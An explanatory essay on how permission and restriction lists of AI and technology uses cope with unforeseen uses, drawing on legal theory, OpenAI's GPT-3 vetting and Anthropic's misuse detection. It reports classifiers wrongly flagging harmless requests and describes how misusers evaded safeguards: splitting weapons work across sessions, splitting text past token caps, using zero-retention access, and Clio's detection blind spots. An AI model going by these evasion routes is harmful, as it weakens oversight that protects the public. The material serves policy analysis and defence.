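# How closed lists of permitted uses cope with uses nobody foresaw

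## Closed lists of uses and what a new use does to them

Laws, export controls, AI companies' usage policies and software permission systems often govern a technology by listing uses of it. A closed list is meant to be complete, so a fixed rule settles every use that is not on it. Such lists are appealing because anyone can read one, and two people who check the same use against it will mostly agree. But technologies gain abilities after the list is written, and people find uses for those abilities, some valuable and some harmful, that the list does not include.

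Suppose an insurance company allows its staff to use an AI model for "summarising" and "translating". The list suits the model the company bought, which takes in text and gives back text. Then the developer ships an update that lets the model operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a public test version of such an ability on 22 October 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). A claims clerk now wants the model to open forty scanned letters and copy the policy numbers into a spreadsheet. The company never decided to exclude this task, because nobody there had thought of it. It is not translating and is hardly summarising, so it is an unlisted use, meaning one that no entry clearly covers.

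### Permission lists and restriction lists

Whether the clerk may go ahead depends on the default rule, which is the rule for uses the list does not name. The insurer has a permission list, so staff may do only what an entry names. It could instead have written a restriction list, which names what staff may not do (say, "no decisions on claims" and "no medical advice") and leaves them free to do everything else. Under that list the clerk could start this afternoon, but a colleague could also have the model log in to a broker's website every night and copy out other firms' customer records, because nobody thought to forbid either use.

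The same new ability has produced a different failure in each kind of list. Permission lists tend towards ossification, in which a list goes on blocking legitimate new uses because nobody updates it. Restriction lists tend towards leakage, in which harmful new uses pass. But a permission list can also leak when a harmful use fits the words of a permitted one, as when someone asks the model to "summarise" a neighbour's stolen letters. A restriction list can also ossify, for example if an old ban on "automated access to customer files", aimed at crude copying scripts, now stops the clerk.

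In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, told designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, an idea it credits to E. Glaser ten years before. Saltzer and Schroeder assume that some objects in any large system will get too little thought. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to result in a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in one that excludes tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. This difference holds only partly for lists of uses, because the clerk will complain about a refusal, but the policyholder whose claim would have moved faster doesn't know that a list prevented it.

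Most AI usage policies are restriction lists. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, dates to 12 November 2026, centres on prohibitions that apply to all users and use cases. A customer whose new use falls under no prohibition or special requirement may begin. Most export-control lists have the same default, although they name items rather than uses. The US Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics and gives each a five-character code. Police helmets and shields, for example, are 0A979. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explains that an item under the department's jurisdiction but not on the list goes into a residual class called EAR99. According to the International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)*, most products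 end up in that class and in most situations need no licence.

True permission lists are less common, and the clearest legal example comes from copyright. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress may exempt particular classes of works from the ban. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, each exemption lasts three years and then needs renewal. Approval-only AI programmes, in which staff may use a model only for purposes their organisation has cleared, are also permission lists, as are software allowlists, which name the programs that may run on a machine. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency, covers both software denylists ("allow-all,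 deny-by-exception") and allowlists ("deny-all, permit-by-exception"). It tells organisations to review and update either kind of list but lets them decide how often.

Real documents mix the two defaults, so it often makes sense to classify individual clauses. Anthropic's policy generally permits what it does not prohibit, but it prohibits systems that infer a person's emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Within that clause, any use that is not listed is prohibited. A drama school that wants a model to tell students which emotion their faces convey therefore falls under the prohibition, because teaching acting is neither a medical nor a safety reason.

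### Why nobody can finish the list in advance

A more careful author might have foreseen the clerk's spreadsheet, but not every such case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of why. In a lecture at Harvard in 1957, he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly bars a car, but it is unclear whether it bars bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. General words have plain cases, on which everyone agrees, and a fringe of cases where there are reasons for and against applying the word and no convention decides. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. Rules for interpreting the words shrink the fringe but don't remove it, because they also use general words.

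In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart argues that the difficulty goes deeper than language, so longer definitions would not remove it. Rule-makers are "men, not gods". They do not know all the facts that will arise, and for that reason their own aims are partly unsettled. Suppose a child turns up at the park with an electric toy car. The rule-makers had chosen quiet over cars, buses and motorcycles, but they had never pictured the toy and so had never chosen between quiet and a child's pleasure in it. Because there is no hidden intention to find, whoever applies the rule has to make that choice now. The insurer is in the same position, because it never weighed an hour of a clerk's time against the risk of letting a model operate on its claims system.

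Hart grants that rules could provide for every case in advance if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all of them and every way they could combine. Even a small world of this kind would have more combinations than a drafting committee could consider. Twenty yes-or-no features of a model's use, such as whether it involves personal data or whether a person checks the result, give 1,048,576 combinations. Computer use adds a twenty-first feature, which doubles that number.

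A keeper of a list may want to freeze the meaning of each word and apply it mechanically, an attitude Hart calls formalism. Formalism makes decisions predictable, though it means the keeper settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". If "summarising" always means making a short text out of a long one, the keeper has to refuse the clerk's request and allow the summary of the stolen letters.

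The legal scholar Lon Fuller took the point further in his reply to the lecture, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He asked what should happen if some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle by any dictionary. Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller took Hart to claim that a word's ordinary meaning settles the plain cases, and offered the truck as a counterexample. Whether or not that reading was fair to Hart, the example is awkward for anyone who keeps a list, because a perfect match between a use and an entry does not prove that the entry's author would have wanted the result.

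One alternative to a closed list is to state the aim. Lawyers call a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour a rule and "drive reasonably" a standard. The standard already covers vehicles that nobody has invented, but a driver cannot be sure beforehand what it requires. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. Rules typically take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the adjudicator. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules.

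A rule has to be written only once, however many cases it then decides, so rules are most useful where the same case keeps coming back. A new use is rare at first, which suggests judging the first few instances under a standard and adding an entry to the list once they become common, provided someone competent is available to judge them.

Hart adds that flat rules work only where one feature of an act, such as that it kills someone, nearly always outweighs the circumstances. By that test, a ban on designing biological weapons should keep working well as new cases arise, but a list entry for "summarising" should work badly, because almost all that matters about a summary is whose text it is and what the reader will do with it.

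Anthropic has made a similar choice about how its models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which the company uses to train Claude's values and conduct, acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. It still generally favors cultivating judgment, because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". It keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be severe, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where lacking a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Anthropic's customers therefore face a list, while the model they use works mostly from something closer to a standard.

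### Four ways to take in a new use

A keeper who stays with a closed list has four ways of dealing with a use that is not on it.

The easiest response is interpretation. Somebody decides whether an existing entry covers the use, and the text doesn't change. The insurer's compliance officer could hold that pulling policy numbers out of letters is a kind of summarising. On Hart's account this is a choice, though she can defend it by pointing to resemblances. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which applies legal theory to AI, finds common ground between Hart and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: rules get their meaning from the way people interpret them in different contexts, and the interpretations accumulate. They accumulate only if somebody records them, because if a ruling stays in the officer's inbox, the next clerk has to ask again.

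An individual exception lets one user or group do something otherwise barred, without changing the list. Anthropic's policy provides for contracts that tailor the use restrictions to certain government customers. The company also runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, in which applicants can get access with adjusted safeguards, so that automatic filters do not block legitimate specialist work. Exceptions are quick for those who get them, but they do not help users who do not know to apply. A long run of similar exceptions is a fair sign that the text is out of date.

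Catch-all clauses work differently, because drafters write them before the new use exists. They cover unlisted cases according to purpose, user or effect. An exporter of an EAR99 item may still need a licence if the item is going to an embargoed country, an end user of concern or a prohibited end use, even if the item looks harmless. Anthropic's ban on using its products to violate "any other applicable laws" expands whenever a legislature passes a relevant law, without Anthropic having to revise it. Both clauses restrict uses, but a permission list could also have a catch-all that admits any use no riskier than the listed ones. Such a clause is easy to draft, but someone must then judge the risk. Every catch-all in effect adds a standard to a list of rules, along with the uncertainty of applying a standard.

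The last of the four options is amendment, which changes the text for everybody. It is the only one that gives later readers a list they can rely on as written. It is also usually the slowest, and sometimes the list's keeper lacks the power to do it, because the keeper can add only what the law above the list allows. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the Copyright Office turned down a request to add AI security research to the digital-lock exemptions under Section 1201. Suzy Wilson of the Office said that the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

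### The stages of amendment lag

Amendment lag is the time between the appearance of a new use and a changed list taking effect. It has five stages: the use appears, someone responsible for the list notices it, someone judges whether to allow it, someone changes the text, and the change takes effect. The other three ways of allowing a new use are faster because they skip stages. For an interpretation, someone must notice and judge the use, but nobody has to change the text. The same is true of an individual exception, except that the applicant does the noticing. A catch-all clause needs no new drafting because it was written in advance.

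Computer use is a real example in which the lag can be measured. When the ability came out in October 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had been in effect since 6 June. On 15 August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced revisions that covered, among other things, agentic use, in which the model carries out tasks through software instead of only answering. It cited rapid advances in such abilities over the previous year. The new text took effect on 15 September 2025, 328 days after the ability's public release. The last 31 of those days were notice to users.

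Most of that time passed somewhere between the second stage and the fourth, and outsiders cannot easily tell where. Anthropic knew about the ability from the start because it had released it, but it could not know on the first day what customers would do with it. One could argue for counting the delay only from when customers first did something that the old text handled badly. Because the policy was a restriction list, developers could use the new ability throughout those 328 days, subject to the general prohibitions already in force. A permission list would have kept them from using it for that whole period.

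The right remedy depends on which stage causes the delay. Better monitoring shortens the time it takes to notice a new use but doesn't speed up a slow committee, and a faster committee doesn't help if the list can change only at set times. Under section 1201, for example, a use that everyone has noticed and nobody opposes still has to wait for the next three-year round.

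## Choosing what happens to a use that is not on the list

A three-year wait for an amendment does the most harm when the default rule forbids the new use in the meantime. If the default allows new uses, harmful ones can continue until somebody notices and stops them. The keeper of the list can choose a default by estimating how much harm each would do.

### Comparing the costs of the two defaults

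Take one unlisted use, and let p be the chance that it is harmful. A harmful use does damage worth h each week, and D weeks pass before someone detects it and stops it. A good use brings a benefit worth b each week. If the default forbids it, people go without that benefit for L weeks, the length of the amendment lag. The expected costs are:

- allowing: p × h × D
- forbidding: (1 − p) × b × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that the insurer guesses 2% of unlisted uses are harmful, that a harmful use does 100 units of harm a week, and that the firm would catch it in 2 weeks. A good use brings 1 unit of benefit a week, and changing the list takes 52 weeks, close to the 47 that passed before Anthropic's revised policy covered computer use. The expected loss from allowing an unlisted use is then 0.02 × 100 × 2 = 4, and the expected loss from forbidding it is 0.98 × 1 × 52, or about 51. The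 insurer should allow unlisted uses, even though a harmful use does a hundred times as much harm in a week as a good one does good, because harm is unlikely and brief, while forbidding a use would almost certainly lose a year of benefit.

The result is fairly robust. With the other figures fixed, forbidding becomes cheaper only if p rises above about 21%, harm goes undetected for more than 25 weeks, or the insurer can amend its list within four weeks.

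Suppose that a harmful use also does irreversible one-off harm of 10,000, such as by publishing every customer's medical records. That adds 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 to the expected loss from allowing, bringing it to 204, compared with 51 from forbidding, so the insurer should forbid. Better monitoring would not change this, because the 200 remains even if the firm catches the use on its first day. Allowing would become the better choice again only if the chance of harm fell below about one in 200 or the amendment lag stretched to four years. For most lists, then, whether a single use could do lasting damage probably matters more than any of the weekly figures.

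The least reliable input is p, because nobody has data on unforeseen uses. The calculation also holds only if people obey the list. Someone who means to steal customer records may ignore it, in which case forbidding unlisted uses blocks the good ones and prevents little of the harm. Since p varies from one area to another, the insurer could set different defaults, such as allowing any new use that involves only its own marketing copy and forbidding any that involves medical files.

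### Fail-safe defaults and the cost of writing rules

Saltzer and Schroeder would have told the insurer to forbid the unlisted use. They advised basing access on permission, a principle called fail-safe defaults, and Levchenko (2017) was still showing students the page four decades later in *CSE 127*, a computer-security course. In terms of the comparison, they argue largely that L is short for a wrong refusal and D is long for a wrong permission. If the insurer needed a year to detect harm and a week to correct a refusal, allowing would cost 104 and forbidding about 1.

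Those times are realistic for files on a computer. An employee who cannot open one complains, and an administrator can change the setting that afternoon. With a list of uses, a complaint only alerts the keeper, and the rest of the amendment lag follows. Fail-safe defaults therefore suit a list of uses only if its keeper can amend it quickly or grant exceptions.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that a conservative design must rest on arguments "why objects should be accessible, rather than why they should not". This puts the burden of argument on the person who proposes a use, whatever the figures for D and L. That person often knows most about the use and is well placed to make the case. But making a case takes much the same effort for a trivial use as for an ambitious one, so people with small, harmless uses are the most likely to give up.

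The trade-off Kaplow describes between the work of writing rules and the work of applying standards also bears on the earlier decision of whether to study a use and write an entry for it before anyone asks. Suppose the insurer needs 40 hours to research and draft an entry and 2 hours to judge one request on its merits (these figures are also invented). The entry saves time only after 20 requests. Most uses a drafting committee could think of will never attract that many, so a sensible committee leaves them out. A use's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it is harmful, since it usually means only that nobody expected enough demand to justify the work.

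The default rule takes the least work of any rule because one sentence settles every case that nobody studied, but it will settle some of them wrongly. Kaplow calls these errors overinclusiveness, when a rule catches conduct it should leave alone, and underinclusiveness, when it misses conduct it should catch. A keeper can use his comparison to decide when a use is worth studying, and the formula above to estimate the harm from the default's mistakes until the use is studied.

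A keeper can also forbid each new use until a reviewer has looked at it. Suppose each use waits four weeks for review and reviewers catch nine out of ten harmful uses. In the insurer's first example, the expected cost, excluding the reviewers' pay, is then about 4.3, slightly more than the 4 for allowing everything. In the example with the irreversible harm, it is about 24, far below both 204 and 51. So review is worth having where a use could do lasting damage and reviewers can recognise the danger in advance.

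### How OpenAI vetted GPT-3 applications

OpenAI ran a system of this kind for GPT-3, a language model that it opened to outside developers in June 2020. Developers used the model through an API, an interface that let their software send it text and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) offered the API for "virtually any English language task" but said it could not anticipate all the consequences. It therefore limited access to approved customers and use cases, and developers had to pass a production review before their applications went live.

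OpenAI's published review questions began with "Is this a currently supported use case?" Reviewers also asked how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. The supported categories worked as a permission list, since nobody could launch anything outside them without OpenAI's agreement. But the other questions called for judgment, so an application in a supported category could presumably still fail. OpenAI said it would keep refining the categories to support more applications and draw finer distinctions among the uses that worried it.

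OpenAI gave a lot of weight to how open-ended an application was. It thought misuse especially likely where people could generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It favoured applications with constraints, such as human review of the output, a filter, a restricted range of topics or a cap on length. In effect, the company was trying to turn a general-purpose model into a set of narrow tools whose uses it could list.

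The requirement applied to almost everyone. Tingiris (2021) warned in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, that the only way to find out whether OpenAI would allow an application was to submit it. According to Packt's *Going live*, a section of the same book, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, even if they were all the developer's colleagues. Anyone who launched without approval risked losing access immediately and perhaps permanently. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user called Cents asked whether an application that only formatted documents needed approval, and another user asked about one that searched text but generated none. The reply was that anything serving more than five people needed a review, including search. Under this default, even applications that look harmless, like these two, had to wait for review.

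Nine months after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 live applications and tens of thousands of developers. Many of those developers were only experimenting, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't measure refusals. OpenAI reviewed every application and required safeguards such as rate limits, user verification or a human check on the output. It had also set its content filter to err on the side of caution, accepting more false alarms.

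### Almost always, case by case, or never

By 2021 OpenAI's use-case guidelines sorted applications into three groups: almost always approved, decided case by case, and disallowed. *Exploring GPT-3* rated its sample application, which answered questions only from a file its developer supplied, "Almost-always approvable", though approval was not guaranteed. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, an OpenAI employee told Harish that the company disallowed applications that misled users into thinking a human was replying. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts either, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026).

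For uses in between, OpenAI often based its decision on the length of the text, counted in tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes). It sometimes approved summarisers, but only if they took in no more than a paragraph, or 150 tokens, and used OpenAI's content filter. It disallowed tools that wrote more than about two sentences, or 30 tokens, on a topic the user chose.

Limits like these are easy to check but also easy to get round. In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the 150 tokens applied to a user's whole text or to each request sent to the model, and concluded that OpenAI might approve a tool that split a 600-token text into four requests. If so, the limit restricted how developers wrote their code more than what their users could do. Another developer noticed that a user might upload a document and ask questions about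 it through a different part of the API, which would in effect summarise it without a summariser.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains why the company limited the length of outputs. Earlier influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles, so OpenAI expected long texts to be the danger. It then ran a pilot in which a small number of customers could generate longer texts. The caps turned out to have little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts spreading misleading content were the greater risk. This was one of several ways in which misuse differed from what the company had feared. While the caps applied, developers lost the benefits of longer texts and seem to have gained little safety.

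OpenAI did not apply the caps evenly. In the thread *Content Completer requirements library*, one developer pointed out that Conversion.ai was generating about a paragraph at a time, some 70 tokens over the limit of 30. Another had got 147 tokens from a rival product, ShortlyAI. An OpenAI employee replied that other factors could affect a decision, such as approval under earlier rules or work with selected partners who were helping the company develop its guidelines. He added that many products used other companies' models for some features, which OpenAI's rules didn't cover.

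There were reasons for both kinds of exception. Withdrawing an old approval could wreck a business that relied on it, and the long-text pilot needed a few customers who could exceed the limit. But the lag put newcomers at a disadvantage while their established competitors sold a feature that OpenAI denied them. The first developer asked whether OpenAI was helping to create monopolies for companies that "came 'before'". The cost comparison misses this complaint because it adds up the lost benefits without accounting for who loses them.

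Other developers mainly wanted to know what OpenAI would approve. In another forum thread, *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples*, jkane asked to see approved requests. An OpenAI safety employee replied that reviewers mainly assessed safety, not originality, and tried to give feedback with each refusal so that the developer could fix the product. One developer worried about spending too long meeting every requirement for a product that customers might not want. Another could not tell whether an application in the grey area was likely to pass or almost certain to fail. Published decisions would have helped both of them, as published rulings help people predict how a court will apply a standard.

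The review also missed some new uses, because it examined applications and some uses came from the people using them. In 2020 Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, built Project December, a service on which customers could shape their own chatbots. Futurism reported the following year that one man had used it to imitate his dead fiancée, and that OpenAI had told Rohrer to dilute the project or shut it down. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI told Rohrer that the product broke its guidelines in many ways and set three conditions: stop customers from building their own chatbots, filter sensitive topics, and install a tool to monitor users. The first condition would have ended every use that customers had invented, whether harmful, harmless or, like the imitation of the fiancée, hard to classify.

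### From vetting to monitoring

OpenAI dismantled the system in steps. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list for access but kept reviewing applications (OpenAI, 2021). It also banned some kinds of content, including adult content, because it could not reliably tell harmful cases from acceptable ones, and it intended to relax the ban as its filters improved. Comparing the defaults supports that reasoning, because a company that cannot recognise harmful cases cannot count on stopping them after a week or two, and the permissive default then loses its main advantage.

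On 25 October 2022, OpenAI announced that developers no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with its policies. Fifteen days later it stopped requiring them to register applications at all and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. In February 2023 it merged its rules on use cases and content into a single set of usage policies. These changes reversed the default, so that a developer whose use broke no rule could launch it at once and OpenAI would step in afterwards if it found a problem.

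The old system's text was updated often. Its changelog lists nine updates between 26 February 2021 and 9 November 2022, or about one every eleven weeks. The updates could not remove the delay, because even applications in the "almost always approved" group had to go through a reviewer. A permission list that let people start on listed uses without asking would have spared those developers the queue and kept the review for everyone else.

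Developers had mixed feelings about the change. In the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled long delays under the old system and welcomed the faster new one. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misread the rules, and a third wanted approval in principle beforehand. Under the old review, developers waited longer but got an answer before spending most of the money.

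OpenAI said it made the switch because it expected monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse" and to reduce friction for developers, according to a notice that a developer copied into the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, from March 2023, listed the end of pre-launch review among changes that followed six months of customer feedback, and said better automated monitoring had made it possible. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, for *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data*, that the "overwhelming majority" of applications had passed the vetting and that monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year. TechCrunch presented the change as new, although the changelog dates it to the previous autumn.

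Two of these reasons fit the cost comparison. If nearly every application was acceptable, p was low, and if monitoring had improved, D was short. But the approval rate is a poor estimate of p. Developers had read the guidelines before they applied, and some had presumably dropped ideas that were bound to fail or changed a product after a first refusal. Reviewers would therefore have approved most applications even if the review was deterring much misuse. The claim about monitoring is more relevant, but OpenAI's announcements gave no figures for it. They also omitted the number of refusals, the usual waiting time and the rate of violations before and after the switch, any of which would help to show whether monitoring worked better than vetting.

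TechCrunch suggested a commercial motive as well. An automated system reduced the work of OpenAI's review staff and let the company take on more developers and applications, when it was under growing pressure to make a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft. This motive is compatible with the official reasons, since a review that stops few harmful applications and delays many good ones is also bad for revenue. But it makes the decision alone weak evidence that vetting had failed as a safety measure. The insurer's second example suggests that prior approval can still be worthwhile where a mistake would do lasting damage. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required prior approval for some uses, including national security and law enforcement.

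## Finding unlisted uses and measuring the list's errors

When OpenAI stopped vetting applications in 2022, developers no longer told it what they planned to build, so it had to learn about new uses from what people did with its models. OpenAI wrote in its first EU transparency report that it "cannot predict all beneficial or abusive uses" and so has staff look for new kinds of abuse.

### Applications and refusals

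The keeper of a permission list learns of an unlisted use when somebody asks for it. If eleven clerks ask the insurer's compliance officer whether the model may copy policy numbers into a spreadsheet, she learns that the list is missing an entry and roughly how useful that entry would be.

The officer hears only from people who think it worthwhile to ask. A clerk who sees "summarising" and "translating" on the list may assume that other uses are forbidden and type the numbers in by hand. The officer's records then look the same whether nobody wanted the use or everybody gave up on it. A very strict list can even seem to fit well, because it discourages the requests that would have exposed its gaps. Good uses that never happen leave no record, so ossification is harder to see than leakage, where a harmful use usually leaves a victim or a log entry.

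Restriction lists produce few applications of any kind, so their keepers depend more on complaints from people they have already stopped.

### Appeals against bans

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. The table shows its latest figures alongside earlier ones from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

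| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold between the last two periods, while successful appeals grew about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic was therefore reversing a larger share of its bans, but the total number of wrongful bans is hard to estimate because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in early 2026. About 1.2 million bans were wrong if those users were typical of everyone banned, or 42,000 if everyone with a good case appealed. The number is probably closer to 42,000, because people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, but some wrongly banned users surely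 didn't appeal either.

These figures are also not a count of harmful uses. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists several grounds for a ban, including breaching the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported country. The periods may not be comparable either. Anthropic (2025) described the 690,000 bans it reported for the first half of 2025 as enforcement of the Usage Policy alone, whereas the later pages also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

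OpenAI discloses less. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but not for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI files separate data on its EU services. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can count as several actions and that warnings count as suspensions, so adding up the suspensions would overstate how many people lost access.

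An appeal may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the list. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts. A reply in another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, mentions a "mass suspension event" on 5 July 2026. Restoring accounts after such a fault raises the reversal rate, even if every rule on the list is sound.

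### What abuse investigators find

Investigators start instead with people who are doing harm. OpenAI's March 2022 account of its first two years with GPT-3 is an early record of how far investigators' findings can differ from what a list's keeper expected. OpenAI had built its guidelines and detection systems around risks identified in research, such as misleading political content and malware. It went on to stop hundreds of actors who were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products through spam and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI admitted that it took longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

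The original fears were more incomplete than wrong. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned accounts behind romance scams and fake law firms, as well as accounts running influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is also about influence operations.

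Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It identifies writing software for conventional weapons as a new category of misuse and describes six cases of weapons development, procurement or intelligence gathering. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

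This was a new pattern of behaviour but not an unlisted use, because Anthropic's Usage Policy already prohibited weapons design and development. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests and missed others, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. Amending the list would not have helped, so the case counts as a failure of enforcement rather than leakage. Anthropic has since added automated classifiers to detect weapons work.

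Two cases involving toxins come closer to a gap in the rules. One researcher built an atlas of venom peptides and a system for optimising them, and another redesigned a range of toxins by computer. Both projects had largely therapeutic aims, but the same methods could yield poisons. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through by design, because the company had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these compounds were novel. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so its records show a breached rule in each case, but that rule had nothing to do with toxins. To find out whether the list has a gap, the keeper has to ask what would have happened if the researcher had lived in a supported country.

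Other operations looked innocent at the level Anthropic's systems examined. A Russian procurement manager made ordinary requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists while buying goods that Anthropic believes were for government and defence customers. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles, which chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of a normal role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. A list entry that describes what the model is asked to write will miss cases like these, because the harm lies in what the customer does with thousands of acceptable answers.

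Investigators cannot examine conversations that Anthropic doesn't store. One platform for virologists in unsupported countries reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no record of conversations. Its developers also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic could block a use without learning whether the block had prevented it.

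Case studies cannot show how common a type of misuse is. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and novel. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A larger collection of cases has part of the same problem, because the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study of cyber misuse are all ones the company had already caught and banned.

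### How Clio groups conversations

A keeper who wants to see ordinary use as well has to look at the logs, which are far too large for people to read and full of private information. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system at Anthropic that has AI models do the reading. It works in five steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software records simpler facts, such as the number of turns.
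2. Another program converts each description of a task into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of a set of centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
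4. The system groups thousands of small clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "Writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by features such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

For a permission list, that last option may be the most useful. A large cluster of refused but harmless requests is one of the few signs that the list has ossified, though it misses people who never tried.

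To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio put them under the right broad heading 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can recover categories its makers already had in mind, but it is less clear how often it would isolate a use that nobody had imagined. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the clustering can handle rare topics badly. The method is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

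In a sample of one million conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Smaller clusters included dream interpretation, running fantasy role-playing games and modelling traffic flow. A committee drafting a list of permitted uses would be unlikely to include any of these smaller uses.

Clio also exposed abuse that was invisible in single conversations. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Investigators removed the accounts after finding that they were working together, which broke Anthropic's policy even though no individual conversation did.

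Anthropic ran Clio on conversations involving computer use after it launched that ability in October 2024. By the time the Clio paper appeared in December, staff had already used the results to refine safeguards and act against accounts, so they had noticed the first problems within about ten weeks. The revised policy came 328 days after the launch, and most of that time was probably spent deciding what the policy should say and writing it.

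The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for clusters where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about networks, and players discussing the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

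Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. In ordinary runs it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. A new use often begins with a handful of specialists, so a list keeper who relied on these runs would learn of it late. For safety work, Anthropic drops the minimum and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts. Even then, Clio detects only patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also exclude some customers with zero-retention agreements from the analysis.

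### Reports from outside

Outsiders can see what happens to a model's output after it leaves the company. Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Anthropic had the relevant conversations in its own systems in both cases, but it started looking because of information from outside.

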